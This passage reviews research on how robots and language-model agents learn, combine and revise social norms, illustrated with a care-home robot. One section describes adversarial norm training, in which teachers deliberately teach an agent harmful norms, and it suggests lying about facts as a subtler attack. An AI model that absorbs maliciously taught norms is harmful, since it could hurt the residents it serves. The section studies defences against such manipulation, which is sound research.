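The people who rated the robot scenes were strangers looking at pictures, and did not experience the robot's behaviour themselves. Averaging their scores loses further information. A mean of 3 can come from 15 people who don't mind the behaviour or from a group split between 1 and 5, and the robot would seriously offend someone only in the second case. *StARS* (2026) partly addresses this by modelling appropriateness for individual people.

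Feedback would also be more useful if it included reasons. Tjomsland and colleagues asked raters to explain their scores, and one accepted cleaning in an empty living room because the noise would disturb nobody. Their classifier did not use these explanations, though a later system, *GRACE* (2024), does use explanations. An explanation can give a care home a condition to check, such as whether a room is empty, which a score of 4 alone does not. The home could also ask its staff separately whether they mind what the robot did and whether the home's rules allow it.

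## Can an agent learn explicit norms one at a time?

A condition such as "the room is empty" is easier to check if the robot stores its norms as statements that people can read. The care home could then look up the rule on knocking, see when it applies and change it, without searching thousands of training examples. Researchers have built such agents, which learn from single corrections, from sentences or from watching others. Few of their tests include a norm that changes, but the learning rules are simple enough that we can work out what would happen if a norm did change.

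### Growing and trimming rules

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught a robot which objects it may pick up, collect or throw away. All of its rules forbid something, and it treats everything else as allowed. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that it must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. It also keeps a list of verdicts on particular objects. A new lesson can change the rules in four ways:

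- Forbidden case: the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action everywhere. It adds conditions until the rule still covers the new case but covers as few permitted cases as possible.
- Permitted case: the robot finds each rule that wrongly forbids the case. It cuts out a part that contains this case and as few forbidden ones as possible.
- Stated prohibition: the robot adds conditions to avoid contradicting the permitted cases it knows, then adds the result to its rules.
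- Stated permission: the robot narrows the permission to avoid the forbidden cases it knows, then subtracts the result from its rules.

Suppose a care-home robot has permission to enter the empty lounge, and then someone stops it from entering an occupied bedroom. "Never enter" would also rule out the lounge, so the robot adopts the rule "never enter if occupied". Later, while an alarm is sounding, a nurse calls it into another occupied room. The robot changes its rule to "never enter if occupied and no alarm is sounding", so this one permitted case adds an exception and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

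The robot narrows stated rules because people leave out conditions. Someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may mean only while they are using it. Narrowing is a sensible way to handle exceptions, but it works badly when a rule is repealed. If the manager announces that the robot may now enter occupied rooms, the robot will narrow the permission to exclude the cases where entry was previously forbidden. If it can't narrow the permission enough, it discards the instruction. Somebody would have to delete the old cases first, and there may be many. In one test, the robot also stored its own decisions as correct whenever nobody objected.

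The robot may also misread the first signs that a norm has changed. It revises its rules only when they conflict with more than 10% of the verdicts people have given it. Below that level, it explains a conflicting verdict by changing its estimate of who owns the object.

Tan and colleagues tested rule learning in a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three hidden rules. They gave the robot verdicts for some or all of the blocks and measured how often its rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials:

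| Share of verdicts given | Ownership known | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. When ownership was known and the learning robot had at least half the verdicts, its rules were generally equivalent to the hidden ones. With less information, it often found different rules that happened to fit its data. A person can at least read and correct such a rule, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

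In a second test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, learning only from corrections as it worked. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting blocks and 15 when throwing them away. The hidden rules stayed the same throughout both tests, so the results do not measure how the robot handles a rule that is reversed or repealed.

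### Learning from sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns norms from simple English. The system turns "You should not eat on the bus" into a record with separate entries for the behaviour (eating), the context (on the bus) and the evaluation (forbidden). Another entry records how common the behaviour is, so "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" do not conflict. This fits the distinction Malle and colleagues draw between what a community demands and what its members do.

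The system combines sentences using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that allows a source to leave part of its weight uncommitted. Suppose one source gives 0.6 to "forbidden", another gives 0.5 to "permitted", and each leaves the rest open. To combine them, multiply each weight from the first source by each weight from the second:

| | Second source: permitted (0.5) | Second source: open (0.5) |
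|---|---|---|
| First source: forbidden (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.30 | Forbidden, 0.30 |
| First source: open (0.4) | Permitted, 0.20 | Undecided, 0.20 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by the 0.70 that remains. After rounding, this gives 0.43 for forbidden, 0.29 for permitted and 0.29 undecided. The order of the sources makes no difference, because swapping them only swaps the rows and columns. The support for "forbidden" lies between 0.43, the weight directly behind it, and 0.71, which also counts the undecided weight. A robot can treat a wide range as a sign that it has little evidence and should ask someone.

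Olson and Forbus give each sentence a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 open. Their system believes an answer if the midpoint of its range is at least 0.9. One sentence is enough, because it gives the answer a range of 0.9 to 1. If a second sentence contradicts the first, each answer has about 0.47 and the system believes neither. After that, it believes whichever answer has at least one more sentence supporting it. If the manager has reminded the robot eight times to knock, she would have to announce nine times that knocking is now optional before the robot believed it.

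Every speaker also counts equally. In the paper's example, a bus driver and a sign both allow eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. "Optional" and "forbidden" each end up at about 0.47, even though the driver and the sign probably know the rules better than the friends.

In the test, the system recognised all 100 sentences that stated a norm or a frequency, but it also found norms in 4 of 135 other sentences. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These questions covered the same behaviours and contexts as the training sentences, so the answers show that the system stored and combined what people told it, not that it could apply a norm to a new situation.

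Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), gives sources different weights. In one example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether its people must wear shoes in public. A friend chatting freely in a library says they don't have to, and her statement gets a weight of 0.9. A barista whose boss has just scolded him tells a customer to put on shoes, and his statement gets only 0.3. The combined weights are 0.86 for "not required" and 0.04 for "required", with 0.10 left undecided. Olson also changes Dempster's rule so that considering the same statement twice adds nothing, and no source can be certain enough to cancel out the others.

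A hearer is supposed to estimate a speaker's reliability by asking how often it would itself speak honestly in the speaker's position. Olson admits that a machine with no such experience has no basis for an initial estimate. He also suggests that the system may need to count only each person's latest statement, so that one person can't flood it. That would solve the problem of the manager's eight reminders, but the system would need to know which of her statements came last.

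### When one person changes her mind

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, by Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), describes a calculus that works out which norms a person holds now from a stream of her instructions. It keeps every statement with its time. The order of statements is central because a later one can block conclusions drawn from an earlier one, without either having to be rewritten or deleted.

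The kind of norm determines what it implies about more general and more specific actions. A requirement extends to more general actions, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. A prohibition extends to more specific actions, so someone who must not cook must not cook peppers. If an action is optional, more general actions are not forbidden and more specific ones are not required.

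Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about what happens when these conclusions meet. If two instructions concern the same action, the later one wins wherever both apply. If one action is a special case of the other, the result can depend on which instruction came first:

| First instruction | Second instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cook vegetables | You must help me cook vegetables | Helping is required; cooking peppers without helping is still forbidden |
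| You must help me cook vegetables | Do not cook vegetables | All cooking of vegetables is forbidden, including helping |

For other pairs of norms, the order makes no difference. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, because a person can cook something else. Designers of multi-agent systems often resolve conflicts by preferring the more specific norm. Olson and colleagues call this a "red herring", because in their calculus it gives the right answer only when the norms don't actually conflict.

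Repeal works well here, because a single statement that knocking is optional overrides eight earlier reminders to knock. The robot can also work out which norm the manager held in May, and it needs to know this to judge the complaint about the nurse.

Exceptions are less safe because the result depends on the order of the instructions. Suppose the manager first tells the robot to knock before entering, then tells it not to knock during an alarm. The later instruction takes priority during alarms, and the knocking rule still applies the rest of the time. But if she gives the alarm instruction first, the knocking rule takes priority even during alarms, so the robot will knock when it shouldn't. Preferring the more specific norm would have given the right answer in either order, so it seems too hasty to dismiss that strategy when the norm is more specific about the situation rather than the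 action.

The calculus would also settle the dispute over the August order, which forbids the robot to enter an occupied room without staff. Because that order is the latest, the robot would wait for staff even during an alarm. Olson and colleagues defend their emphasis on sequence by saying that they model one person's changing beliefs, whereas earlier work on legal reasoning treated norms as an unordered set. This is reasonable for a friend giving instructions in her kitchen. But a care home adds rules for years without repeating every exception, and under this calculus it would have to write "except during an alarm" into each new rule.

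The paper contains proofs but no experiment. In his dissertation, Olson corrects the conditions for blocking a conclusion and describes an implementation called SocialBot, which can refuse to tell one user what another likes if the second user has forbidden it. He warns that, without restrictions, the system may have to check infinitely many possible objections to a conclusion. He also says that the calculus, which depends on order, should be combined with the evidence theory, which does not, but that he does not yet know how. The care home would need both, because staff remarks are evidence about a rule, while the manager's announcements can change it.

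### Inferring rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), a learner infers unstated norms by watching three experienced agents eat apples, clean a river and avoid each other's land in a simulated orchard. It starts by assigning a low probability to each of 68 possible norms. These include prohibitions, such as taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps when it gets too dirty.

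The learner assumes that all other agents know the norms and pursue their own interests while following them. When an agent passes up something it would normally want, the learner takes this as evidence of a norm. Roughly, it updates the odds of each norm like the Bayesian agent described earlier, using observed actions instead of reports.

Suppose a learner sees an agent walk past apples on a neighbour's land without taking any. Using invented figures, say the agent would do this 90% of the time if a norm forbade taking them and 20% of the time otherwise. Each such walk then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 4.5. If the learner starts by giving the norm a probability of 5%, that rises to 19% after one walk and 96% after four.

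The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan point out that methods that learn by trial and error from punishment have needed millions. The exception was an obligation on farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which the learner took as evidence that there was no such norm. Its confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4 at the end. A robot in an understaffed care home could make the same mistake if nurses rarely manage to answer a call within two minutes, and conclude that nobody expects them to.

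The learner also accepted norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so further observation added some real norms but more false ones. Some false norms came from coincidence. Because the cleaners kept the river from ever becoming more than 55% dirty, the learner concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Other false norms overlapped with real ones because the learner judged each candidate separately. A rule about a river that was 40% dirty could gain support from behaviour that a rule about 30% already explained.

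In another experiment, older agents died and new ones replaced them. A limit on eating apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but all the original obligations died out, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had few agents to copy. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through. That left others with less to observe, so the group could lose an obligation even if no agent forgot it.

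In none of these experiments do the experienced agents deliberately change a norm. The learner would probably be slow to drop a well-established norm, because this kind of updating ignores the order of observations and so gives old ones as much weight as new ones. With the invented figures above, after observing agents pass the apples 50 times without taking any, the learner would have to observe 35 agents taking apples before the odds of the norm returned to even.

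### Teaching the agent to do harm

An agent that accepts norms from people can learn bad ones, as Tay did. In a mild example from the ownership robot's demonstration, the robot refused to throw away an object for a second user because the first user owned it. The second user then claimed the object as his own, and the robot threw it away.

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) responds with five moral axioms, which are basic norms that teaching cannot change. Four forbid harming an agent, hindering freedom, acting unfairly and hindering access to resources, and the fifth requires helping an agent. The system first tries to derive a verdict from these axioms and its general knowledge, and uses what people have taught it only if this fails. For instance, its general knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a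 kind of harm, so it will classify kicking a dog as forbidden no matter how many people say otherwise.

The researchers tested the system on examples from psychological studies of whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. For example, a child hitting a brother is a moral wrong, while a boy entering the girls' bathroom breaks a convention. They then reversed the verdicts to create an "Inverted World", where people teach that hitting others and eating with one's fingers are required. An ideal agent would reject the lesson about hitting and accept the one about eating with one's fingers.

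| Cases | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 resisted | 0 of 27 resisted |
| Moral, based on an obligation | 1 of 7 resisted | 0 of 7 resisted |
| Conventional | 74 of 75 learned | 75 of 75 learned |

The system with axioms resisted 28 of the 34 bad moral lessons. The only convention it rejected involved talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base linked to harm.

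The axiom about helping failed because requirements extend only to more general actions, so "you must help" does not imply that you must help this injured person now. The system therefore accepted the lesson that one should not help someone who is injured, which is a serious gap for a care-home robot. Olson and Forbus suggest using more specific duties or checking whether failing to help would break one of the prohibitions.

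The system without axioms scored zero, as expected, because it was built to accept what its teachers told it. The perfect score on prohibitions also calls for some caution. The researchers added concepts to the knowledge base when the axioms required them, and where earlier studies disagreed on whether a case was moral or conventional, they chose the label that matched the axioms. The test shows that axioms can block bad lessons when the right factual links are in place, but it did not measure how often those links would be present in an unfamiliar situation.

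The teachers in the Inverted World also lied only about norms. A better attack might be to lie about facts, for example by teaching the robot that residents like being restrained or that a harmful drug is safe. The robot would still have its axiom against harm, but it would no longer recognise the harm.

### Who chooses the axioms?

In both the 2023 paper and the dissertation, the developers choose a small set of very abstract norms for the agent. Olson argues that an agent that learns only from its teachers can hold correct moral views only by luck, because slightly different teachers would have taught it the opposite. A critic could object that the developers are teachers too, with more power. Olson answers that very abstract norms depend less on any one society's outlook. He also wants the developers to choose as if behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without considering their own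 place in society. He says he is "not sure" that he has answered the critic.

Abstract norms are easier to agree on partly because they leave much undecided. For example, Olson asks whether a surgeon who cuts a willing patient breaks the axiom against harm. He suggests that axioms might supply reasons for and against an action and leave the final judgement to a person. This seems wise, but it weakens the protection against bad instructions, because the person judging could be the one who gave them.

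Verdicts derived from an axiom can change when the facts do. In Olson's example, drunk driving is wrong because it harms people, so it would not be wrong in a video game where nobody gets hurt. The axioms themselves cannot change this way. Suppose the home tells the robot not to open the exit for residents with dementia who might wander into traffic. If its knowledge base counts this as hindering freedom, the robot will reject the instruction however often staff repeat it, and only someone with access to the axioms or the knowledge base can fix the problem. The robot should resist a malicious teacher in this way, but not a responsible manager. A workable system would need a separate procedure for revising axioms, with a record of who approved each change, but neither work provides one.

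### Someone has to supply the words

An agent can store a norm explicitly only if it has terms for the actions and conditions involved. The ownership robot could refer only to an object's owner, colour or location, so it could not have learned a rule about fragile objects. The orchard learner could choose only among the 68 norms its designers had listed. A care-home robot with a term for knocking but none for signalling with a light could learn that knocking is now forbidden, but not that it should use a light instead.

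A larger vocabulary makes this less likely but takes a lot of work. Olson and Forbus used NextKB, a knowledge base with nearly a million facts, and still had to add concepts by hand. Olson also wrote about fifty rules for turning sentences into norms. On 105 short sentences, his system recognised 48 of 50 norms and misclassified 2 of the other 55 sentences as norms. It needed hand-set preferences to choose the right meanings of words, such as reading "eat" as having a meal. It would also treat "Karli should not eat in the library" as a rule for everyone.

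Language models could now do much of this translation. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using them to turn legal documents into formal rules, or to judge behaviour against a norm written in plain language. But the model has to match each update to the rule it changes. If it files the March notice under "knocking on doors" and the June notice under "making noise outside bedrooms", the robot may keep both rules without detecting that they conflict. The stored rules are readable, so a staff member who checks the list after each update could spot the mistake.

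## Can an agent learn from moral cases and corrections?

Staff who can't write a general rule can often say what the robot should have done at one particular door, and why. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States develop much of their law this way, one decision at a time. In 2022 the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms by the same method. In a talk on the proposal, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) suggested a robot childminder as one application. The proposal is based on Horty's argument in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, rather than writing and amending rules.

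### How one decision settles another

A decided case has three parts: the facts, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome. Each relevant fact is a consideration in favour of one side or the other. Suppose the facts are X and the decision goes to one side because of R. For any set V of considerations on the winning side and any set U on the losing side, the case ranks V above U if

U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

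The reason stated for a decision, alone or with further support, outranks any reasons the losing side had in that case. A later decision must not contradict this ranking.

Suppose the care-home robot delivers medicine at night and has to either enter a room or stay out. The nurse thinks medicine matters more than sleep, and the manager thinks the opposite, but they have agreed to respect each other's decisions. Two situations come up:

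- Room 4: medicine is due, but the resident is asleep and has a visitor. The nurse is on duty.
- Room 7: medicine is due, but the resident is asleep. The manager is on duty.

If Room 4 comes first, the nurse sends the robot in because the medicine is due. Medicine now ranks above sleep, above a visitor, and above both together. At Room 7, the manager would like to keep the robot out, but her only reason is that the resident is asleep. Sleep already ranks below medicine, so she has to send the robot in. If Room 7 comes first, she keeps the robot out because the resident is asleep, and the nurse then has to keep it out of Room 4 too.

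| Which case came first | Room 4 | Room 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Room 4 | Enter | Enter |
| Room 7 | Stay out | Stay out |

The people, their opinions and the two situations are the same in both rows, yet both verdicts change. They change because staff decide the cases in a different order, and each decision limits the next. The robot's learning method is not the cause, since it combines the rankings from all the finished cases and can read them in any order. A home might accept the effect of order so that it can treat residents alike. But this also means that whoever is on duty first makes the rule for everyone, which is a poor way to settle anything important.

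Later decisions can still make exceptions to earlier ones. Suppose the resident of Room 7 has left a note asking not to be woken. The manager may keep the robot out because of the note, despite the nurse's earlier decision, since there was no note at Room 4. Medicine still ranks above sleep, but a note now ranks above medicine.

A case is more useful when it includes the reason for the decision. Suppose the nurse's first case had been Room 2, where the resident was asleep, had missed dinner, and was due for medicine. If the nurse sends the robot in "because the medicine is due", the robot can also use that reason to decide what to do in Room 7. If the home had stored only her verdict, as in Delphi's training data, the case would show only that medicine and a missed dinner together outweigh sleep, and the robot couldn't work out from it what to do in Room 7.

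### When earlier cases conflict

All this assumes that the earlier decisions are consistent. But the nurse and the manager might decide the cases of Rooms 4 and 7 on the same evening without consulting each other. The record would then rank medicine above sleep and also sleep above medicine. If every new decision had to leave the whole record consistent, no further decision would be allowed, even on an unrelated matter.

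Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* (2022), develops a suggestion of Horty's: a new decision only has to avoid adding a new contradiction. She proves that at least one decision is then always permitted, and that the decider never faces two opposite requirements. She also reduces the check to a search for two kinds of earlier case:

- A defeater went the other way. The reason for the new decision was present in it, but lost to a reason that is also present now.
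- A supporter went the same way. Its reason is part of the new reason, and it won against at least everything that now stands on the other side.

A decision is forbidden only if it has a defeater and no supporter. Suppose the resident of Room 9 is due for medicine, has missed dinner, and is asleep. Room 4 is a defeater for the decision to stay out because he is asleep. Room 7 is not a supporter, because the resident there had not missed dinner. The robot must therefore go in, even though the two earlier cases contradict each other. In a room exactly like Room 7, either decision would be allowed.

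The check is also quick. Canavotto's method needs at most 150 comparisons when there are 50 earlier cases on each side. With ten possible considerations on each side, comparing every set on one side with every set on the other would take more than a million.

When both decisions are allowed but each contradicts some earlier case, she suggests preferring the one with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is sensible when staff disagree with each other, but it works badly when someone changes their mind. If medicine outranked sleep in eight earlier cases, a decision the other way adds a new contradiction, so the manager isn't allowed to make it. If the manager makes it anyway, there are still eight cases against the new ranking and only one for it.

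A reversal therefore requires some way of setting old cases aside. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the rank of each court and the time of each decision to a related model. The extended model can represent cases that do not bind later courts because they were overruled or were decided in ignorance of a binding authority. The paper also identifies when rank and time together are enough to give a single answer. The care home could likewise record who made each decision and when, so that the manager could overrule the nurse's decisions or her own earlier ones.

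There is some experimental evidence on conflicting precedents, though it comes from law. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, used 201 American court opinions on whether police had enough suspicion of drugs to prolong a traffic stop. Annotators had marked which of 18 considerations, such as nervous behaviour, were present in each case. The researchers predicted the outcomes of a fifth of the cases from the rest and repeated this with 30 random splits. A precedent applied if the new case was at least as strong for the side that had won it. (The data did not include the courts' stated reasons.)

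| Method | Cases answered | F1 on those cases | F1 on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all applicable precedents agree | 68.7% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Follow the majority of precedents | 82.9% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weight precedents by past reliability | 85.9% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning method | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the last column, the researchers filled in the more common outcome wherever a method gave no answer. The methods then differ by only about two points, so the choice between them hardly matters on these data. The first method looks best for a robot that can ask somebody, because it declines to answer about a third of cases and does noticeably better on the rest. The random splits ignore dates, so a method could learn from a 2020 case to predict one from 1995. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the methods would adapt to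 a change in the law.

### Corrections at the bridge

The nurse and the manager gave their decisions before the robot acted. More often, someone will notice a mistake afterwards. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that learns from complaints about its mistakes. In their example, the agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over water. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person also falls in.

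The agent learns to deliver packages by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. A separate module holds its moral rules, each of which links a fact to an obligation. The module blocks any move that would break an obligation currently in force. The agent starts with no rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" states what it should have done and why. The agent adds this as a rule if it does not already have it, and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time.

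Suppose the agent has learned to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but has not ranked these rules. Now one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the way.

1. To reach the drowning person, the agent would have to move down onto the bridge, which the waiting rule forbids. It can't satisfy both rules, so it picks one at random, say waiting.
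2. The module blocks the move down. The agent may still go left, right or up, pull someone out of a neighbouring square, or do nothing. It does nothing.
3. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person in the water, because that person was drowning.
4. The agent already has this rule, so it only adds the ranking: rescue above waiting. Next time it will go to the rescue.

A single correction resolved the dilemma without changing what the agent does in ordinary cases. When someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, for example, it still waits, as it should.

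A correction can also settle priorities that nobody has considered, because the agent ranks the new rule above every rule it was following, including those that didn't conflict with it. Suppose the care-home robot worked this way. It is outside a room, following two rules: knock before entering, and don't leave the medicine trolley unattended. An alarm sounds inside, and the robot keeps knocking. A nurse tells it that it should have gone straight in because of the alarm. The robot now ranks the alarm rule above both of the others, although it could have taken the trolley in with it. A week later an alarm sounds at the top of some stairs, and the robot leaves the medicines in the corridor. That may be the right choice, but nobody decided that responding to an alarm should take priority over staying with the trolley.

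### Two judges who disagree

Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but their definitions already determine its effect. Suppose a second judge sees the agent going to the rescue and objects that it should have waited, because someone was on the bridge. The agent now ranks waiting above rescue, but it also keeps its earlier ranking of rescue above waiting, because it never removes a ranking.

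A rule binds the agent only if no higher-ranked rule that applies in the same situation contradicts it. In the dilemma, each rule now ranks above the other, so neither is binding and the module blocks nothing. The agent can then do whatever delivers the package fastest. This could mean knocking one person off the bridge and leaving the other to drown, an outcome both judges were trying to prevent.

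Repeating either correction would not help, because the agent ranks a corrected rule above the rules it was following, and in the dilemma it is no longer following any. A correction that gave a new reason could help, because it would create a new rule with nothing ranked above it. The method is order-robust here, but only because the agent ends up with no moral rule for the dilemma whichever judge speaks first.

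A designer could easily change this by having the agent replace the old ranking whenever it receives the opposite one. That would be right when a manager reverses her own decision but wrong when two nurses are arguing, so the robot would again need to know who was speaking and with what authority.

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first working version of the agent. In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned reasons from corrections and acted on the obligations that followed from them. The corrections came from a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that the agent can learn from a judge with settled views, but they don't show whether it can learn from judges who disagree or change their minds.

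Dargasz also considers an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing people, and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. The thesis calls this arguably sound reasoning. That seems doubtful unless the agent can get both people out in time, which a ranking of rules doesn't take into account. Dargasz does discuss the criticism that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities.

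A correction also can't teach the agent how to do something new. Baum and colleagues assume that the designers have already listed, for every obligation in every position, the first moves that would fulfil it. Dargasz's version has separate components for carrying out different obligations, but Dargasz leaves to future work the task of training them while the agent is still acquiring its reasons.

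### Stored cases for language models

A language model can take a case written in ordinary prose, without a list of considerations or a formal ranking. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a way to collect such cases, using legal advice as their example. They started with 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

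In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what makes one kind of reply more appropriate than another. For the question about the game company, they wanted to know whether any players were minors and whether the advertisers were collecting data too. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question that changed such details. In one variant of the game company question, the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. The last step is to ask members of the public to rate five kinds of reply to each question, from a refusal to a detailed answer, for appropriateness and possible harm.

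Since the cases stay outside the model, a developer can move them to another model, and a care home could withdraw an outdated case without retraining. But Feng and colleagues mainly describe how to build a repository, and only discuss how a model might use it. The ratings also concern what a chatbot should say, so they express a norm for chatbots rather than a judgment of the game company's conduct.

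Their rating questions do not ask for reasons either. The experts explain which features matter, but a member of the public who rates a detailed answer 2 out of 5 does not have to say which feature of the case made the answer inappropriate. A model would have to guess that feature before applying the rating to a new question. A person can check a proposed decision against the ranking in the court model, but here they would have to trust the language model to pick the old case most like the new one.

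### Should a moral precedent bind?

Judges often have to follow a precedent they think is wrong, but it is less obvious that anyone should do so in ethics. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) proposes that moral precedents support defeasible arguments about a new case, which stand unless something defeats them, rather than strictly forcing a verdict. It gives formal rules for turning precedents into arguments, then applies a standard theory of argumentation to decide which arguments a rational person should accept. Roughly, in that theory, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack one another and can counter every attack from outside.

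On this view, the nurse's decision about Room 4 would give the manager an argument for sending the robot into Room 7, but she could reply that the nurse had misjudged how urgent the medicine was. If nobody answered her objection, the robot could stay out. A hasty first decision would do less damage than in the court model, and nobody would have to formally overrule it to correct it.

Defeasible precedent would give the robot less definite guidance. If the nurse defends her decision and each argument attacks the other, either could be acceptable, and somebody still has to choose. Binding precedent seems better for the home's own rules, because the robot should do what the manager has decided even if it can construct a good objection. Defeasible precedent suits the question of what those rules ought to be, which staff and residents should probably argue about themselves.

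### Who picks out the considerations?

Like the explicit rules described earlier, all of these methods depend on someone identifying what matters in a case. In the bridge world, the program labels each state with facts such as "a person is drowning". In a real building, a robot would have to work out such facts from what it sees and hears.

A label that is too broad can make sensible decisions look contradictory. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, found an example in the same collection of drug-stop cases. Some courts found enough suspicion when the only consideration present was "vehicle contents suggest drugs", while others did not when several other considerations also supported suspicion. The label tended to mean clear signs in the first group, such as a strong smell of marijuana, and weaker ones in the second, such as a faint odour or syringes. Splitting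 the label in two would probably remove the conflict, whereas a more sophisticated way of counting precedents would only hide it.

The way considerations are grouped also matters. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, by Canavotto and Horty, gives an example in which two parents decide whether their children may have ice cream. Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class. Her mother says yes, reasoning that Emma's behaving at home matters more than her misbehaving at school. Later Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks his father. If the record contains the broader descriptions, the father has to say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If it contains only the specific acts, the mother's decision was about folding clothes, so the father is free to refuse.

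Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on AI and law, objects that such in-between categories have no standing in law, because the people who build the computer models invent them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the areas of law he has in mind, but they are interested in normative reasoning generally, and the mother did give "she behaved at home" as her reason. This is a good reply when the decider states the category herself, but it does not help if an engineer adds it afterwards, because the engineer would then be deciding Max's case.

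The court model also assumes that each consideration always favours the same side, but many moral considerations can favour either side, depending on the circumstances. Silence behind a resident's door is a reason to stay out at midnight, when she is probably asleep, but a reason to go in at noon, when she may have collapsed. The designers could replace "silence" with "silence at night" and "silence by day", but only if they anticipated that the time of day matters.

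Asking for reasons at least makes a missing consideration easier to find. Suppose the nurse keeps the robot out of one room with a visitor but sends it into another room with a visitor, and the robot's records of the two rooms are identical. From her verdicts alone, it would look as if she had changed her mind. If she adds that the second visitor was a doctor waiting for the medicine, the designers know which label the robot needs.

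## Can a language model learn a norm while in use?

The robot needs that label only because it reasons from a fixed list of considerations. A language model could read the nurse's explanation in her own words and use it at the next door. Its weights would stay the same, and only its input text would change.

A care home could keep its norms outside the weights in several ways. It could write the knocking rule into the instructions that the model reads before every task. It could give the robot a memory, a record of earlier rounds that the model reads along with each new request. Or it could add a separate component, often a second language model, that rewrites what the main model proposes to do. An update then means changing some text. The home can date the entry, name whoever made it and delete it later, without disturbing the model's other knowledge. (The robot can still forget, but in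 a different way: once an entry drops out of its memory, the entry is gone completely.)

If a notice reads "knock before entering", the model only has to recognise when the notice applies and act on it. Models can fail even at this, as they sometimes did in CounterMoral when the wording changed. If nobody has written the rule down, the model must infer it from what people do and how they react, and it may have no indication that a rule exists.

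### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in a small community of language models. Two members, both running OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, know a rule about how messages must be written, but a newcomer, Google's Gemma-3 4B, does not. All three answer difficult multiple-choice questions and revise their answers over three rounds of debate. If the newcomer's latest message breaks the rule, the members reply only "No response." The newcomer does much better when it can read the members' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the rule.

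The researchers wrote 48 rules. Thirty-eight concern ordinary features of a message, such as including a smiley or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Each run covers 50 questions. The newcomer at first only watches the members debate, then takes part more and more often.

With nothing but a record of the last ten debates in its prompt, the newcomer answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. It also rarely followed the rule, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. Wynn and colleagues then added one of four components to rewrite the newcomer's drafts:

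| Component | What it does | Messages that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to match patterns in the members' conversations, without stating a rule | 61% |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit | 6%, 12% or 63%, depending on the model |
| Contrastive | Looks for what separates the members' messages from the newcomer's rejected ones | About 48%, averaged with Theory of Mind |
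| Theory of Mind | Tracks what each member seems to believe the rule is, and revises its own guess | About 48%, averaged with Contrastive |

(The 48% is an estimate from the paper's other averages, assuming that each combination of component and model counts equally.)

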